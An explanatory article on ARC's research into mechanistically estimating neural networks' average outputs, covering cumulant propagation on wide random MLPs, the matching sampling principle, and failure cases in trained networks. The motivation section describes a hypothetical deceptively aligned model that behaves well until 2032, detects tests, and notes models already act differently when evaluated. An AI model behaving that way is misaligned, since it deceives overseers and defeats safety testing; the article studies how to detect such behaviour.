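# Do heuristic estimation results on random neural networks carry over to trained networks?

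## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, which may encode a sentence or an image, and outputs another list. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and changing them a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does its task. People normally estimate a network's average output over some range of inputs by running it on a random selection of those inputs and averaging the outputs. This is called sampling, or Monte Carlo estimation.

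The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making advanced AI safe, is trying to deduce that average from the weights, without assuming that untried inputs behave like tried ones. ARC calls the result a mechanistic estimate, or a heuristic estimate in its older writings. In May 2026, its researchers published a method that beats sampling on wide random networks when both use the same amount of compute. Random networks are untrained, and their weights are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The networks people use are trained, and training leaves correlations and regularities in the weights that the method assumes are absent. The method's practical value depends on how much of the result carries over to trained networks, which is still unknown.

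### The network, the average and the cost

ARC's result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network. An MLP alternates two operations. It multiplies the current list of n numbers by an n × n matrix of weights, so that each new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones. Then it applies a fixed activation function to each number separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. One such round makes a hidden layer, each position in the list is a neuron, and the number it holds is its activation. The width of the network is n, and its depth is the number of hidden layers. A last matrix produces the output, so a network with two hidden layers computes

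M(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)).

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) draw every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard way to initialize ReLU networks. The inputs are also Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimator receives one network with fixed weights and estimates that network's expected output, which is the average of M(x) over all such inputs, with one number for each output neuron. The researchers then grade the estimator by its mean squared error, averaging its squared errors over many networks.

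Sampling is the baseline to beat. Its mean squared error with N random inputs is the variance of a single output divided by N. Wu and colleagues measure mean squared error in units of that variance, so sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N in their charts. With 100 inputs, the typical error is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, and reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many inputs. This holds for any network, which is a large part of sampling's appeal.

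They measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications. At width 256, multiplying by one weight matrix takes about 131,000 FLOPs. A network with four hidden layers has five matrices, so running a million samples takes roughly 650 billion FLOPs.

### Why samples may not be enough

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in estimating average outputs because a probability can be written as an average. Suppose a detector reads a model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The model and detector together form a larger function whose average output is the probability of a catastrophe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes training the model to lower this average while a second process searches for input distributions that raise it. Both the training and the search need a good estimate of the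 average.

When the true probability of a catastrophe is well below 1/N, a sample of N inputs will almost always contain none, so the estimate will be zero. Sampling therefore can't be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They call the task of estimating such probabilities efficiently "low probability estimation".

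Failures of that kind exist in current language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests when each was tried once, and to 17.9% at least once when each was tried 10,000 times. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 1.6% and 74.0%. A model that handles a million queries a day will produce a one-in-a-million failure about once a day.

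Developers' tests do not detect misbehaviour that rare. OpenAI researchers replay real user conversations with a new model before release and count how often it misbehaves. For one such exercise, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. At that rate, a billion replies would contain about 30,000 instances.

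Better statistical methods can get more information from the same number of runs. Angell and colleagues steer a model toward harmful answers and then correct for the steering, which matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to query volumes up to a thousand times larger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in small models. These methods may help a lot with accidental failures, but they all start from a collection of runs, and ARC worries about a model whose runs are misleading.

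In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described a hypothetical model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, and behaves perfectly until then. Testers can change the dates on the newspaper articles they feed it, but a capable model may spot the inconsistencies and conclude that it is being tested. A harmful system that poses as a benign one is usually called "deceptively aligned". Williams and colleagues note that models already sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and act differently. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that even a skilled deceiver will occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of catastrophe on test inputs should be higher than a benign model's, if only by a minute amount. A good enough estimator could detect the difference without anyone finding an input that triggers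 a catastrophe.

*Competing with sampling* illustrates how to estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Suppose that the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold at once, and that each holds on one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, but about three million are enough to measure the conditions one by one. This estimate relies on the conditions being independent. If they always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

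### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The same essay contrasts the two kinds of estimate with a function that takes a string of n bits and returns a number. Suppose a crude argument from the function's structure suggests an average of 0, but someone then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would report an average of 1, on the unstated assumption that the hundred inputs are typical. A mechanistic estimator should report 100/2ⁿ, which is less than one ten-millionth when n is 30. Each checked input counts as 1, and the estimate for the others stays at 0 because there is no known structural reason for the checked values to bear on them.

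If the function in fact returns 1 everywhere, the mechanistic answer is badly wrong and the sampler's is right. ARC replies that such a regularity must have a reason, that a short description of the reason ought to exist, and that an estimator given this description will also get the answer right. ARC calls such a description an explanation, or advice. A random network should contain almost no such regularities to describe, so the estimator for random networks works without advice.

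The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is never to assume that unseen input-output behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen, for the whole model or for any part of it. The rule allows random choices. For example, to estimate whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors, a mechanistic estimator can pick m of them at random, score each +1 or −1, and add up the scores, as a sampler would. The sampler then divides the total by m to estimate the average score. The mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the two cases balance and that one number's score carries no information about another's, so it divides the total by 2³⁰ instead.

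### Cumulants, and how to carry them through a network

For MLPs, ARC's estimator uses cumulants to track the distribution of activations from layer to layer. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulant is its variance. For a pair of quantities, the second-order cumulant is their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

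A neuron whose activation is 4 on a quarter of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a variance of 3 and a third cumulant of 6. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance has a third cumulant of 0. If a second neuron has the same activation as the first on every input, the product of the two activations averages 4, which is the product of the means (1) plus the covariance (3). If the neurons fired independently, the covariance would be 0 and the product would average 1.

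Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduced cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits. Wu and colleagues adapt it to MLPs. The user picks a highest order K, and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to that order:

1. Start from the input distribution. For the standard Gaussian every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each matrix, convert the cumulants by an exact rule. A vector of means μ becomes Wμ and a covariance matrix Σ becomes WΣWᵀ; a table of order k needs k copies of W.
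3. At each activation function, approximate. With K = 2, which goes by the name covariance propagation, the algorithm treats the incoming sums as jointly Gaussian. Known formulas then give each neuron's new mean and variance, and the leading term of a series gives the covariance between each pair. Larger K brings in corrections for departures from the Gaussian.
4. Repeat up to the output and read off the mean.

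A small network shows where the error comes from. Its first matrix turns inputs x₁ and x₂ into the sums x₁ and 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which each have variance 1 and have covariance 0.6. After the ReLU, each neuron has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, and the leading term gives a covariance of 0.15 (the exact value is 0.18). The second matrix adds the two neurons together, giving a total with a mean of 0.798, which is still exact, and an estimated variance of 0.98. For the mean after a second ReLU, the Gaussian formula gives 0.916. The true mean is still 0.798, because the sum of two non-negative numbers is never negative, so the second ReLU doesn't change it. The estimate is too high because the Gaussian approximation includes negative values, and setting them to zero raises the mean.

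The method is exact with a single hidden layer, since weighted sums of Gaussian inputs are Gaussian. In deeper layers, it is accurate only if the sums are nearly Gaussian, and a wide random matrix makes them so by mixing many activations into each sum. Circuits in general do not guarantee such mixing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu found covariance propagation reasonable on small random circuits and shallow networks, but warned that it is easy to construct circuits where its estimate is worse than no estimate.

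The size of the cumulant tables limits how high K can go. At width 256, a full third-order table has 16.8 million entries and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion. Wu and colleagues therefore devised a factorized version of the method, which compresses the highest-order table by a factor of n and gives the same answer.

### The result for wide random networks

Their main theorem fixes the depth and lets the width n grow. To reach a mean squared error of order ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² inputs, each taking time of order n², for a total time of order n²/ε². The factorized algorithm takes time of order n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes independent Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and polynomial activation functions. This excludes ReLU, though the authors believe that more work would extend the proof. The theorem also requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n². For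 larger ε², they prove only that the basic algorithm matches sampling up to a constant factor. The error in the theorem is an average over draws of the weights, so it may be larger for a particular network.

The experiments used ReLU networks, with about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with 2 hidden layers, the factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4 hidden layers, the gain was 10 to 100. With 8 hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. Sampling does not get worse with depth, whereas the authors conjecture that the error of their algorithms grows like (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. The algorithms also do poorly on narrow networks, where a higher K can increase the error. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest for better algorithms,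 which starts with networks of width 256 and 8 hidden layers.

These gains are in the number of operations. When compared by running time, the current code often loses to sampling, although it still wins with 2 hidden layers. It spends most of its time in slow Python routines that perform a small share of the operations. The authors expect better engineering to close most of the gap between operation counts and running time.

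For ARC's purposes, the rare-event test matters more. Wu and colleagues took a network of width 256 with 4 hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They ran the algorithm with K = 3, using as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples. With that much compute, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability drops below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm kept its relative error under 30% at probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller, and beyond that no method did much better than guessing zero. The event is artificial, a single neuron's input exceeding a threshold, and very different from a language model deceiving someone. But the method does estimate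 the probability of an event that sampling with the same compute would most likely never produce.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the larger project to a proof by induction, with random networks as part of the base case. ARC expects the inductive step, updating the estimator after each step of training, to be much harder. A small distillation experiment showed that the estimates can guide gradient descent, so the obvious application is to train models against them. But Wu and colleagues write that their method "only has good guarantees for networks at initialization", and they do not expect it to work well throughout training.

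## What it would mean for a result on random networks to carry over

When people ask whether ARC's result carries over to trained networks, they may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The unchanged-algorithm claim: cumulant propagation, run exactly as on random networks, stays accurate on trained ones.
2. The tailored-estimator claim: for each trained network there is some mechanistic estimator, possibly built for that network alone, that does at least as well as sampling.
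3. The train-and-explain claim: a single estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over training runs, if it also receives advice that a second program built up during training.
4. The any-weights claim: a single estimator does at least as well as sampling on any weights at all, if it receives the best possible advice about them.

The theorem about random networks establishes none of these. It bounds an average over independent Gaussian weights, which almost never produce anything like a trained network. The algorithm could fail on every trained network without changing that average. The Alignment Research Center expects to have to adapt the algorithm for trained networks. It has put its hopes in the train-and-explain and any-weights claims, which are both versions of a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle.

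### The matching sampling principle

Write M_θ for a network with architecture M and weights θ, x for a random input and π for the advice. The tolerance ε sets the precision: sampling with 1/ε² inputs has a mean squared error of ε² times the variance of a single output. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center starts from a simple version of the principle. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for all weights θ there is advice π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0:

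- G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is the cost of running the network on 1/ε² inputs, up to a constant factor;
- (G(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)], so the squared error is no larger than sampling's expected squared error;
- G is mechanistic.

Advice can improve an estimate of a circuit's average output. For example, one small circuit computes (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), where each input is independently 1 with probability 1/2. An estimator that treats the two brackets as independent gets 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, but the true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. Given the advice that the brackets share x₂, the estimator can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

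ARC aims only to match sampling because some computations have little structure to exploit. Suppose a circuit's output depends on just ten of its input bits, and its outputs for the 1,024 settings of those bits are effectively random. An estimator with time for 512 evaluations can check half the cases and assign 50/50 odds to the rest. Its mean squared error is about a quarter of sampling's, a modest improvement. ARC expects larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to describe.

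For a while ARC also conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this holds for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of assignments satisfy a random logical formula. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, but the original principle has not been refuted.

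### Keeping the answer out of the advice

The simple version is too easy to satisfy. Since the advice may be as long as the weights, it could just be the network's precomputed average output, and the estimator could print that number.

To rule this out, ARC gives the network a second input, a context c. For a chatbot, c might be the user's first message and x everything that comes later. The advice comes first, then someone draws c at random, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for that particular c. The error bound becomes

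E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

With a ten-bit context there are only 1,024 possible questions, so the advice could still list all the answers for any network with more than a few thousand weights. But the principle covers all architectures, including those with long contexts, and a 100-bit context allows about 10³⁰ questions, far too many to list answers for. ARC endorses this repaired version, which is the precise form of the any-weights claim.

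The bound averages over contexts because accuracy on every context would be too strong a requirement. The context might be the text of a computer program, which the network then runs on x. Advice written before the context is drawn cannot describe that program, so the estimator would have to work out the average behaviour of an arbitrary program without help from the advice.

The estimator also doesn't have to check its advice. Suppose someone tries a huge number of random weight settings and keeps the one with the most extreme average output. Nothing in the structure of those weights explains the extreme average, so the advice can only include it as an unsupported claim. ARC considered a version with verifiable advice, but it needs a running time |θ| times longer, where |θ| is the length of the weights. For a network with a billion weights, that would be about a billion times as long as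 sampling takes.

### Advice built up during training

The any-weights claim leaves open how anyone would find good advice. The Alignment Research Center therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed settles everything random about the run, such as the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step. ARC conjectures that for every T there is an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into advice E(s), with

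Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T)).

The estimator has the same time limit as before, and its error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts:

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), E(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)]].

The explainer has the seed, so it can follow the whole training run and revise the advice as the weights change. If this work takes as long as training, producing a model costs twice as much, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

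Analysing a trained network may require access to its training run. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that if a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. A program that ran alongside training might still record the structure as it formed.

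Wu and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with access to the training run can match any estimation procedure, not only plain sampling. If so, one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies.

An error averaged over seeds can be small even if the estimator is badly wrong on a few networks. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, its true average is 0.01 for almost every seed, and one seed in 10,000 gives a network with an average of 0.5. An estimator that always answers 0.01 satisfies the bound up to a budget of about 400 samples, but not at larger budgets. Within that range it is still badly wrong about the odd network, which a few dozen samples from that network would have revealed. The odd network is the one that matters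 for safety, so a guarantee of this kind is weaker than it may sound.

### Random networks as the case without advice

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) result on random networks is the special case with no learned parameters. Here θ is empty and the context c holds the random weights, so M(c, x) is the output of an MLP with weights c on input x. The average over contexts is then an average over random weights, as in the theorem. The advice can be no longer than a constant times the length of θ, so it is empty too. Alternatively, θ can hold the weights, with a "training" algorithm that draws them at random. The explainer then does not have time to compute anything interesting, so its advice might as well be empty. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* deals with other random problems that need no advice for the same reason.

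ARC has also worked on partly trained networks. These have one very wide hidden layer, with random first-layer weights W and trained second-layer weights v, so W goes in the context and v in θ. Finding an estimator that works for every possible v, given suitable advice, would establish the any-weights claim for this small family of networks. Finding a fast algorithm that extracts the advice from a full record of the training run would also establish the train-and-explain claim for them. In November 2025, ARC reported substantial progress but no complete solution. It did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because that algorithm drops high-order cumulants, which may be the largest ones for a badly chosen v.

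Success on random instances would automatically carry over to all instances if the instances were random computer programs that must halt after a million steps. Every such program has a positive probability of being drawn, so an estimator whose average error shrinks to zero must eventually become accurate on all of them, including any that runs a trained network. But this could take an extremely long time. A particular 1,000-bit program might be drawn with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and its squared error could then be up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the average. With Gaussian weights, even this weak guarantee doesn't hold, because any exact set of weights has probability zero.

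### Which claims imply which

If the unchanged algorithm matches sampling on every trained network, the tailored-estimator claim follows, since the same algorithm can serve as the estimator for each network. The train-and-explain claim also follows for the kinds of training in question, since the advice can be left blank. The any-weights claim does not follow, because it also covers weights that no ordinary training run would produce.

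The any-weights claim implies the tailored-estimator claim, because building the best advice for one network into the estimator gives an estimator for that network. Whether the converse holds depends on what counts as "tailored". If any program counts, the tailored-estimator claim is nearly empty, since a program that prints the right number would satisfy it. If the program must instead be about as short as the weights and answer questions about random contexts, a universal estimator could take it as advice and run it, which would make the two claims nearly equivalent.

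The any-weights claim does not imply the train-and-explain claim, because good advice may exist for all weights and still be too hard to find in the time that training takes. Success on networks trained by gradient descent would not prove the any-weights claim either. But ARC's conjecture includes the any-weights claim as a special case, because it covers every possible training algorithm, including one that ignores its seed and outputs weights that someone chose in advance.

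Mike Winer, a joint first author on the random-network paper, wrote in an online discussion (as Mikewins) that whether trained networks are easier or harder to estimate than random ones "probably depends on the order of quantifiers", that is, on whether the network or the estimator is chosen first. He guessed that many simple trained networks would be not much harder than random MLPs, or possibly easier. But finding one algorithm that works on any trained network must be strictly harder, since untrained networks are a limiting case of trained ones.

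This fits the tailored-estimator claim well. In that claim, the network is fixed before the estimator is chosen, and training can make estimation easier. For example, a network that has learned to output zero on every input is easier to estimate than any random one. In the unchanged-algorithm and train-and-explain claims, the estimator is fixed before the network is chosen, and Winer's argument works as long as zero steps of training count as training. If the claims cover only fully trained networks, the argument doesn't apply, because random networks are excluded. Where it does apply, it shows only that the trained case is at least as hard as the random one. The trained case is strictly harder only if the methods that work on random networks fail on some trained ones.

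The any-weights claim covers random weights along with all others, but its estimator may receive advice about the particular draw, which the algorithm for random networks doesn't get. On random networks alone, estimating with this advice is therefore easier. The principle as a whole still includes the harder problem of estimating without it, because the principle also covers architectures in which the weights are the context.

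### Measuring success on trained networks

One accurate estimate for a trained network is weak evidence that a result carries over, because it may be luck. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one that gives the right answer on 95.3% of inputs. Someone who guessed 95% without looking at the weights would be off by 0.3 percentage points. Sampling takes about 5,000 inputs to reach a typical error that small.

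ARC therefore averages the squared error over many networks and compares it with that of sampling at equal compute. The better method is to train the same architecture repeatedly from different random seeds, which corresponds to the average in the train-and-explain version of the principle. A method that needs less compute is to add random noise to the weights of one trained network and average over the noisy copies. The noise has to be strong enough to change the network's accuracy significantly. Otherwise every copy would score about 95%, and the blind guess would still look good. The same problem can arise with different seeds if every run ends at about the same accuracy.

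The two averages can differ because the noisy copies are not direct products of training, and the noise may destroy delicate structure that made the original network hard to analyse. An estimator might then do well on the copies and badly on fresh training runs.

The compute needed to produce the advice also complicates the comparison. The principle's time limit applies only to the estimator, and the explainer can separately use about as much compute as the training run. That compute could instead be used to draw more samples. If the network trained on ten million examples, it would be enough for at least ten million samples, which would give a mean squared error of at most one ten-millionth of the variance. Producing advice is therefore worthwhile only if it can be used for many different estimates, or for events too rare to sample.

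### The missing definition of "mechanistic"

The principle also requires the estimator to be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Without this requirement, sampling would satisfy the principle, because it runs within the time limit, meets the error bound on average and needs no advice. Nobody can therefore refute the principle without first settling which estimators count as mechanistic. Sampling does not satisfy the stronger conjecture that OpenAI's model disproved, so that conjecture could be refuted without defining "mechanistic", by finding a problem on which no method achieves the speed-up.

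ARC's researchers say that their opinions about what counts are firm enough to guide their work, and cumulant propagation is a clear case. Trained networks raise harder cases. Suppose someone trains a thousand networks by the same recipe, measures each one's average output by sampling, and fits a formula that predicts the average from the weights. The formula needs no samples from the next network, and it might do well in a test averaged over seeds. ARC's working rule, never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, would probably exclude it, since the formula assumes that the new network resembles the old ones. But *Competing with sampling* also offers a rougher test, whether the method avoids random sampling, and it is unclear whether a formula fitted to samples from other networks fails that test.

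The Alignment Research Center (ARC) resolves such cases by judgement in its public contest on random networks. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC awards prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 at its discretion to the methods it thinks most improve understanding of the problem, with a preference for mechanistic ones. Outsiders can check an estimator's error and running time on trained networks themselves, but they would have to rely on ARC's opinion or form their own about whether it is mechanistic.

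## What random weights guarantee and what training changes

ARC's result would carry over most easily if cumulant propagation worked unchanged on trained networks. The proof for random networks helps judge how likely that is, because it shows which properties of the weights keep the error small. The algorithm keeps a layer's cumulants up to order K and discards the rest. The discarded cumulants are tiny when the weights are random, but large for some weights that resemble trained ones. It is an open question how often real training produces such weights.

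### Why truncation is safe for random weights

Two neurons in the same layer receive weighted sums of the same n activations from the layer below. Each activation adds to the covariance of the two sums its own variance times the product of its two weights. The weights have a typical size of about 1/√n, so each product is about 1/n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a total of about √n × 1/n = 1/√n. Correlations among the activations below add terms of the same order. In the variance of a single neuron's sum, the products are squares of weights, which can't cancel, so n of them add up to about 1.

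Cancellation shrinks the higher cumulants further, since they involve products of more weights. Wu and colleagues prove that the cumulants of the incoming sums have the following typical sizes, apart from constant factors:

| Cumulant | Typical size | At n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or variance of one neuron | constant | 1 |
| Covariance of two different neurons | 1/√n | 1/16 |
| Third order | 1/n | 1/256 |
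| Fourth order, with neurons in pairs (i, i, j, j) | 1/n | 1/256 |
| Fourth order, otherwise | 1/n^(3/2) | 1/4,096 |

An estimator that keeps all cumulants up to order K makes its first error at order K + 1, where a typical cumulant has size 1/n^(K/2). Squaring this gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. When K is odd, the paired cumulants of order K + 1 are too large to ignore, so the algorithm also tracks their sum as one extra number. For K = 1, that number is the sum of the neurons' variances. Ignoring constant factors, the mean squared error at width 256 is about 1/256 for K = 1, 1/65,536 for K = 2 and 1/17,000,000 for K = 3. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers, the measured errors followed these 1/n^K curves closely once the networks were wide.

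The proof works upward one layer at a time, holding the errors so far fixed and averaging over the next weight matrix. Each step is valid only because that matrix is independent of everything below it. The proof also relies on the weights within each matrix being independent, with mean zero and equal variance.

Gradient descent computes the change to each weight matrix from the activations below it and the weights above it, so after one step the matrices are no longer independent. The proof no longer applies, but the error may still be small.

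### A neuron paired with itself

Even for random weights, a careless version of the algorithm fails. With K = 2, the algorithm needs the covariance between two neurons after the activation function φ. If their incoming sums Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, the exact covariance is a series:

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) · aₖ(i) · aₖ(j) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The numbers aₖ, called Hermite coefficients, depend only on φ and on the mean and variance of each sum. For a ReLU and sums with mean 0 and variance 1, the series begins 0.25ρ + 0.08ρ², where ρ is the covariance of the two sums. When ρ is 1/16, the second term is 2% of the first, and the percentage is even smaller in wider networks, so the algorithm can safely keep only the first term.

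A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so ρ is 1. The first term then gives 0.25, but the true variance is 0.341, so the estimate misses 27% of the variance at every width. The same problem affects any higher cumulant in which one neuron appears more than once.

Wu and colleagues avoid it with what they call power cumulants. They treat the square of an activation as a separate quantity and compute its average directly, which takes only a one-dimensional integral. For the ReLU, the average square is 0.5 and the squared mean is 0.159, and the difference is the correct 0.341. Cumulants with repeated neurons then reduce to cumulants of powers of different neurons. For example, if X stands for an activation, the third cumulant that includes neuron i twice and neuron j once equals

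Cov[Xᵢ², Xⱼ] − 2 · E[Xᵢ] · Cov[Xᵢ, Xⱼ].

Every covariance in this expression involves two different neurons, so a truncated series is accurate again.

To check that these details mattered, Wu and colleagues removed the power cumulants and the extra number for odd K. The mean squared error then stopped falling with width, as their analysis had predicted. At width 256, this version of the algorithm was no longer competitive with sampling.

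The repair covers a neuron paired with itself, but not two neurons that behave almost identically. If training gives two neurons nearly the same incoming weights, ρ is close to 1 for that pair, and the algorithm will estimate their covariance as about 0.25 when it is about 0.34. Wu and colleagues show that using exact formulas for the covariance of a Gaussian pair would make little difference on wide random networks. These formulas could matter much more in a trained network with many near-duplicates.

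### When small correlations line up

Small covariances can also do damage by adding up. Suppose a layer has 256 neurons, each with variance 2, and every pair has a covariance of either +1/16 or −1/16. The next neuron takes a weighted sum of them, using weights with a typical size of 1/16, so that the squared weights add up to 1. An estimator that ignores covariances will put the variance of this sum at 2. It leaves out 65,280 terms, one for each ordered pair of different neurons, and each is about 1/4,096 in size. Their total depends on how the signs line up:

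| Arrangement | Variance missed | True variance | Mean after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | about 0.09, up or down | about 2 | about 0.56 |
| Weights follow the leading eigenvector | about 2 | about 4 | about 0.80 |
| All covariances and weights share a sign | about 16 | about 18 | about 1.69 |

The last column assumes that the sum is Gaussian with mean 0. The estimator that ignores covariances gives 0.56 in every row.

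The leading eigenvector is the combination of neurons whose variance the covariances increase the most. For random signs at this width, weights aligned with it add about 2√256 × 1/16 = 2 to the variance. (This is also why the neurons need a variance of about 2. With much less, some other combination would have a negative variance, which is impossible.) In the second row, the covariances are no larger than in the first, and the weights have the same typical size. The only difference is that the weights are aligned with the covariances, which no one could detect by inspecting either one alone.

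Gradient descent can produce such a fit because it adjusts the weights to use whatever variation in the layer helps lower the loss. Random weights are drawn without regard to the layer below, so they will almost never fit this well.

Covariance propagation gets the variance right in all three rows because it carries the whole covariance matrix through the weights exactly. But it discards third cumulants, which can also add up instead of cancelling. Suppose the 256 neurons are independent Gaussians with variance 2, except that they all rise by 4 on one input in 16,384. This adds only about 0.001 to each covariance, but it gives each trio of neurons a third cumulant of about 1/256, which is a typical size for a random network of this width.

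If every output weight is +1/16, the weighted sum jumps by 64 on those rare inputs. Covariance propagation correctly computes the variance of the sum as 2.25, but it then treats the sum as Gaussian, which gives a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁹ for a value above 30. The true probability is one in 16,384, so sampling 100,000 inputs would produce about six such values.

This constructed example doesn't show that training produces such a layer. But a group of neurons that respond together to a rare trigger is the kind of thing ARC wants its estimators to catch. An estimator that assumes a Gaussian distribution can be wrong about it by more than 80 orders of magnitude, even though each third cumulant it discards is small. The trigger is easier to see in the higher cumulants, which roughly quadruple with each order and reach about 1 at order seven, but covariance propagation discards those too.

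### Reused inputs and parity

Some structure leaves little or no trace in the low orders. A mild case is the Alignment Research Center's circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), whose average output is 1/8. An estimate that ignores the reuse of x₂ gives 1/16. The difference equals the covariance between the two bracketed terms, so tracking covariances corrects the estimate.

That repair doesn't extend to larger circuits. Suppose ten brackets each combine a shared input x₀ with an input of their own, and the circuit returns 1 only if all ten brackets are 1. This requires all eleven inputs to be 1, so the true average is 1/2,048. Treating the brackets as independent gives about one in a million, which is 512 times too low. Including every pairwise covariance and setting the higher cumulants to zero gives about 1/110, which is 19 times too high.

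In every MLP, each activation feeds all the neurons in the next layer. In a random network this sharing is mostly harmless, because an activation raises some sums and lowers others. In the AND circuit, every use of x₀ moves the sums in the same direction.

Parity is a harder case. Let x₁ to xₖ be independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let y be their product. Any k of these k + 1 variables are independent, because y is still equally likely to be +1 or −1 when one input is unknown. Their joint cumulants up to order k are therefore zero, just as they would be if y were a separate coin flip. The lowest-order cumulant that reflects the dependence is the joint cumulant of all k + 1 variables, which equals 1. If a layer carries both the inputs and y, cumulant propagation misses this dependence until K exceeds k.

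The error is already substantial with two inputs. Suppose the next neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + y − 2), which is 1 when all three quantities are +1 and 0 otherwise. Since y is always +1 when x₁ and x₂ are both +1, the true average is 1/4. Treating y as independent gives 1/8. Covariance propagation replaces the sum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which gives about 0.11. Sampling 400 random inputs would give a typical error of about 0.02.

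Raising K solves the problem only for small parities. A parity of ten inputs needs cumulants of order 11, and at width 256 the full table of these would have about 3 × 10²⁶ entries. Nearly all of them would be useless, since only one cumulant (in its various orderings) describes the parity.

An MLP with bias terms can compute all of these functions exactly on bits, so the examples prove that, for any fixed K, there are weights on which cumulant propagation does badly, but not that gradient descent finds such weights on ordinary tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) predicts that something similar will happen in trained networks, where "specific higher-order deviations can become much more important". Its proposed remedy is to give the estimator advice about which deviations to track.

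### Heavy-tailed weights

The examples so far used weights of similar size. A sum of many activations is nearly Gaussian only if no single term dominates it, and a few very large weights can break this condition.

One way to measure the problem is to calculate the effective width, (Σw²)² / Σw⁴, which is the number of equal weights that would give as much averaging as the actual ones. For 256 equal weights, it is 256. If one weight carries half the total squared weight and the other 255 share the rest equally, it is about 4.

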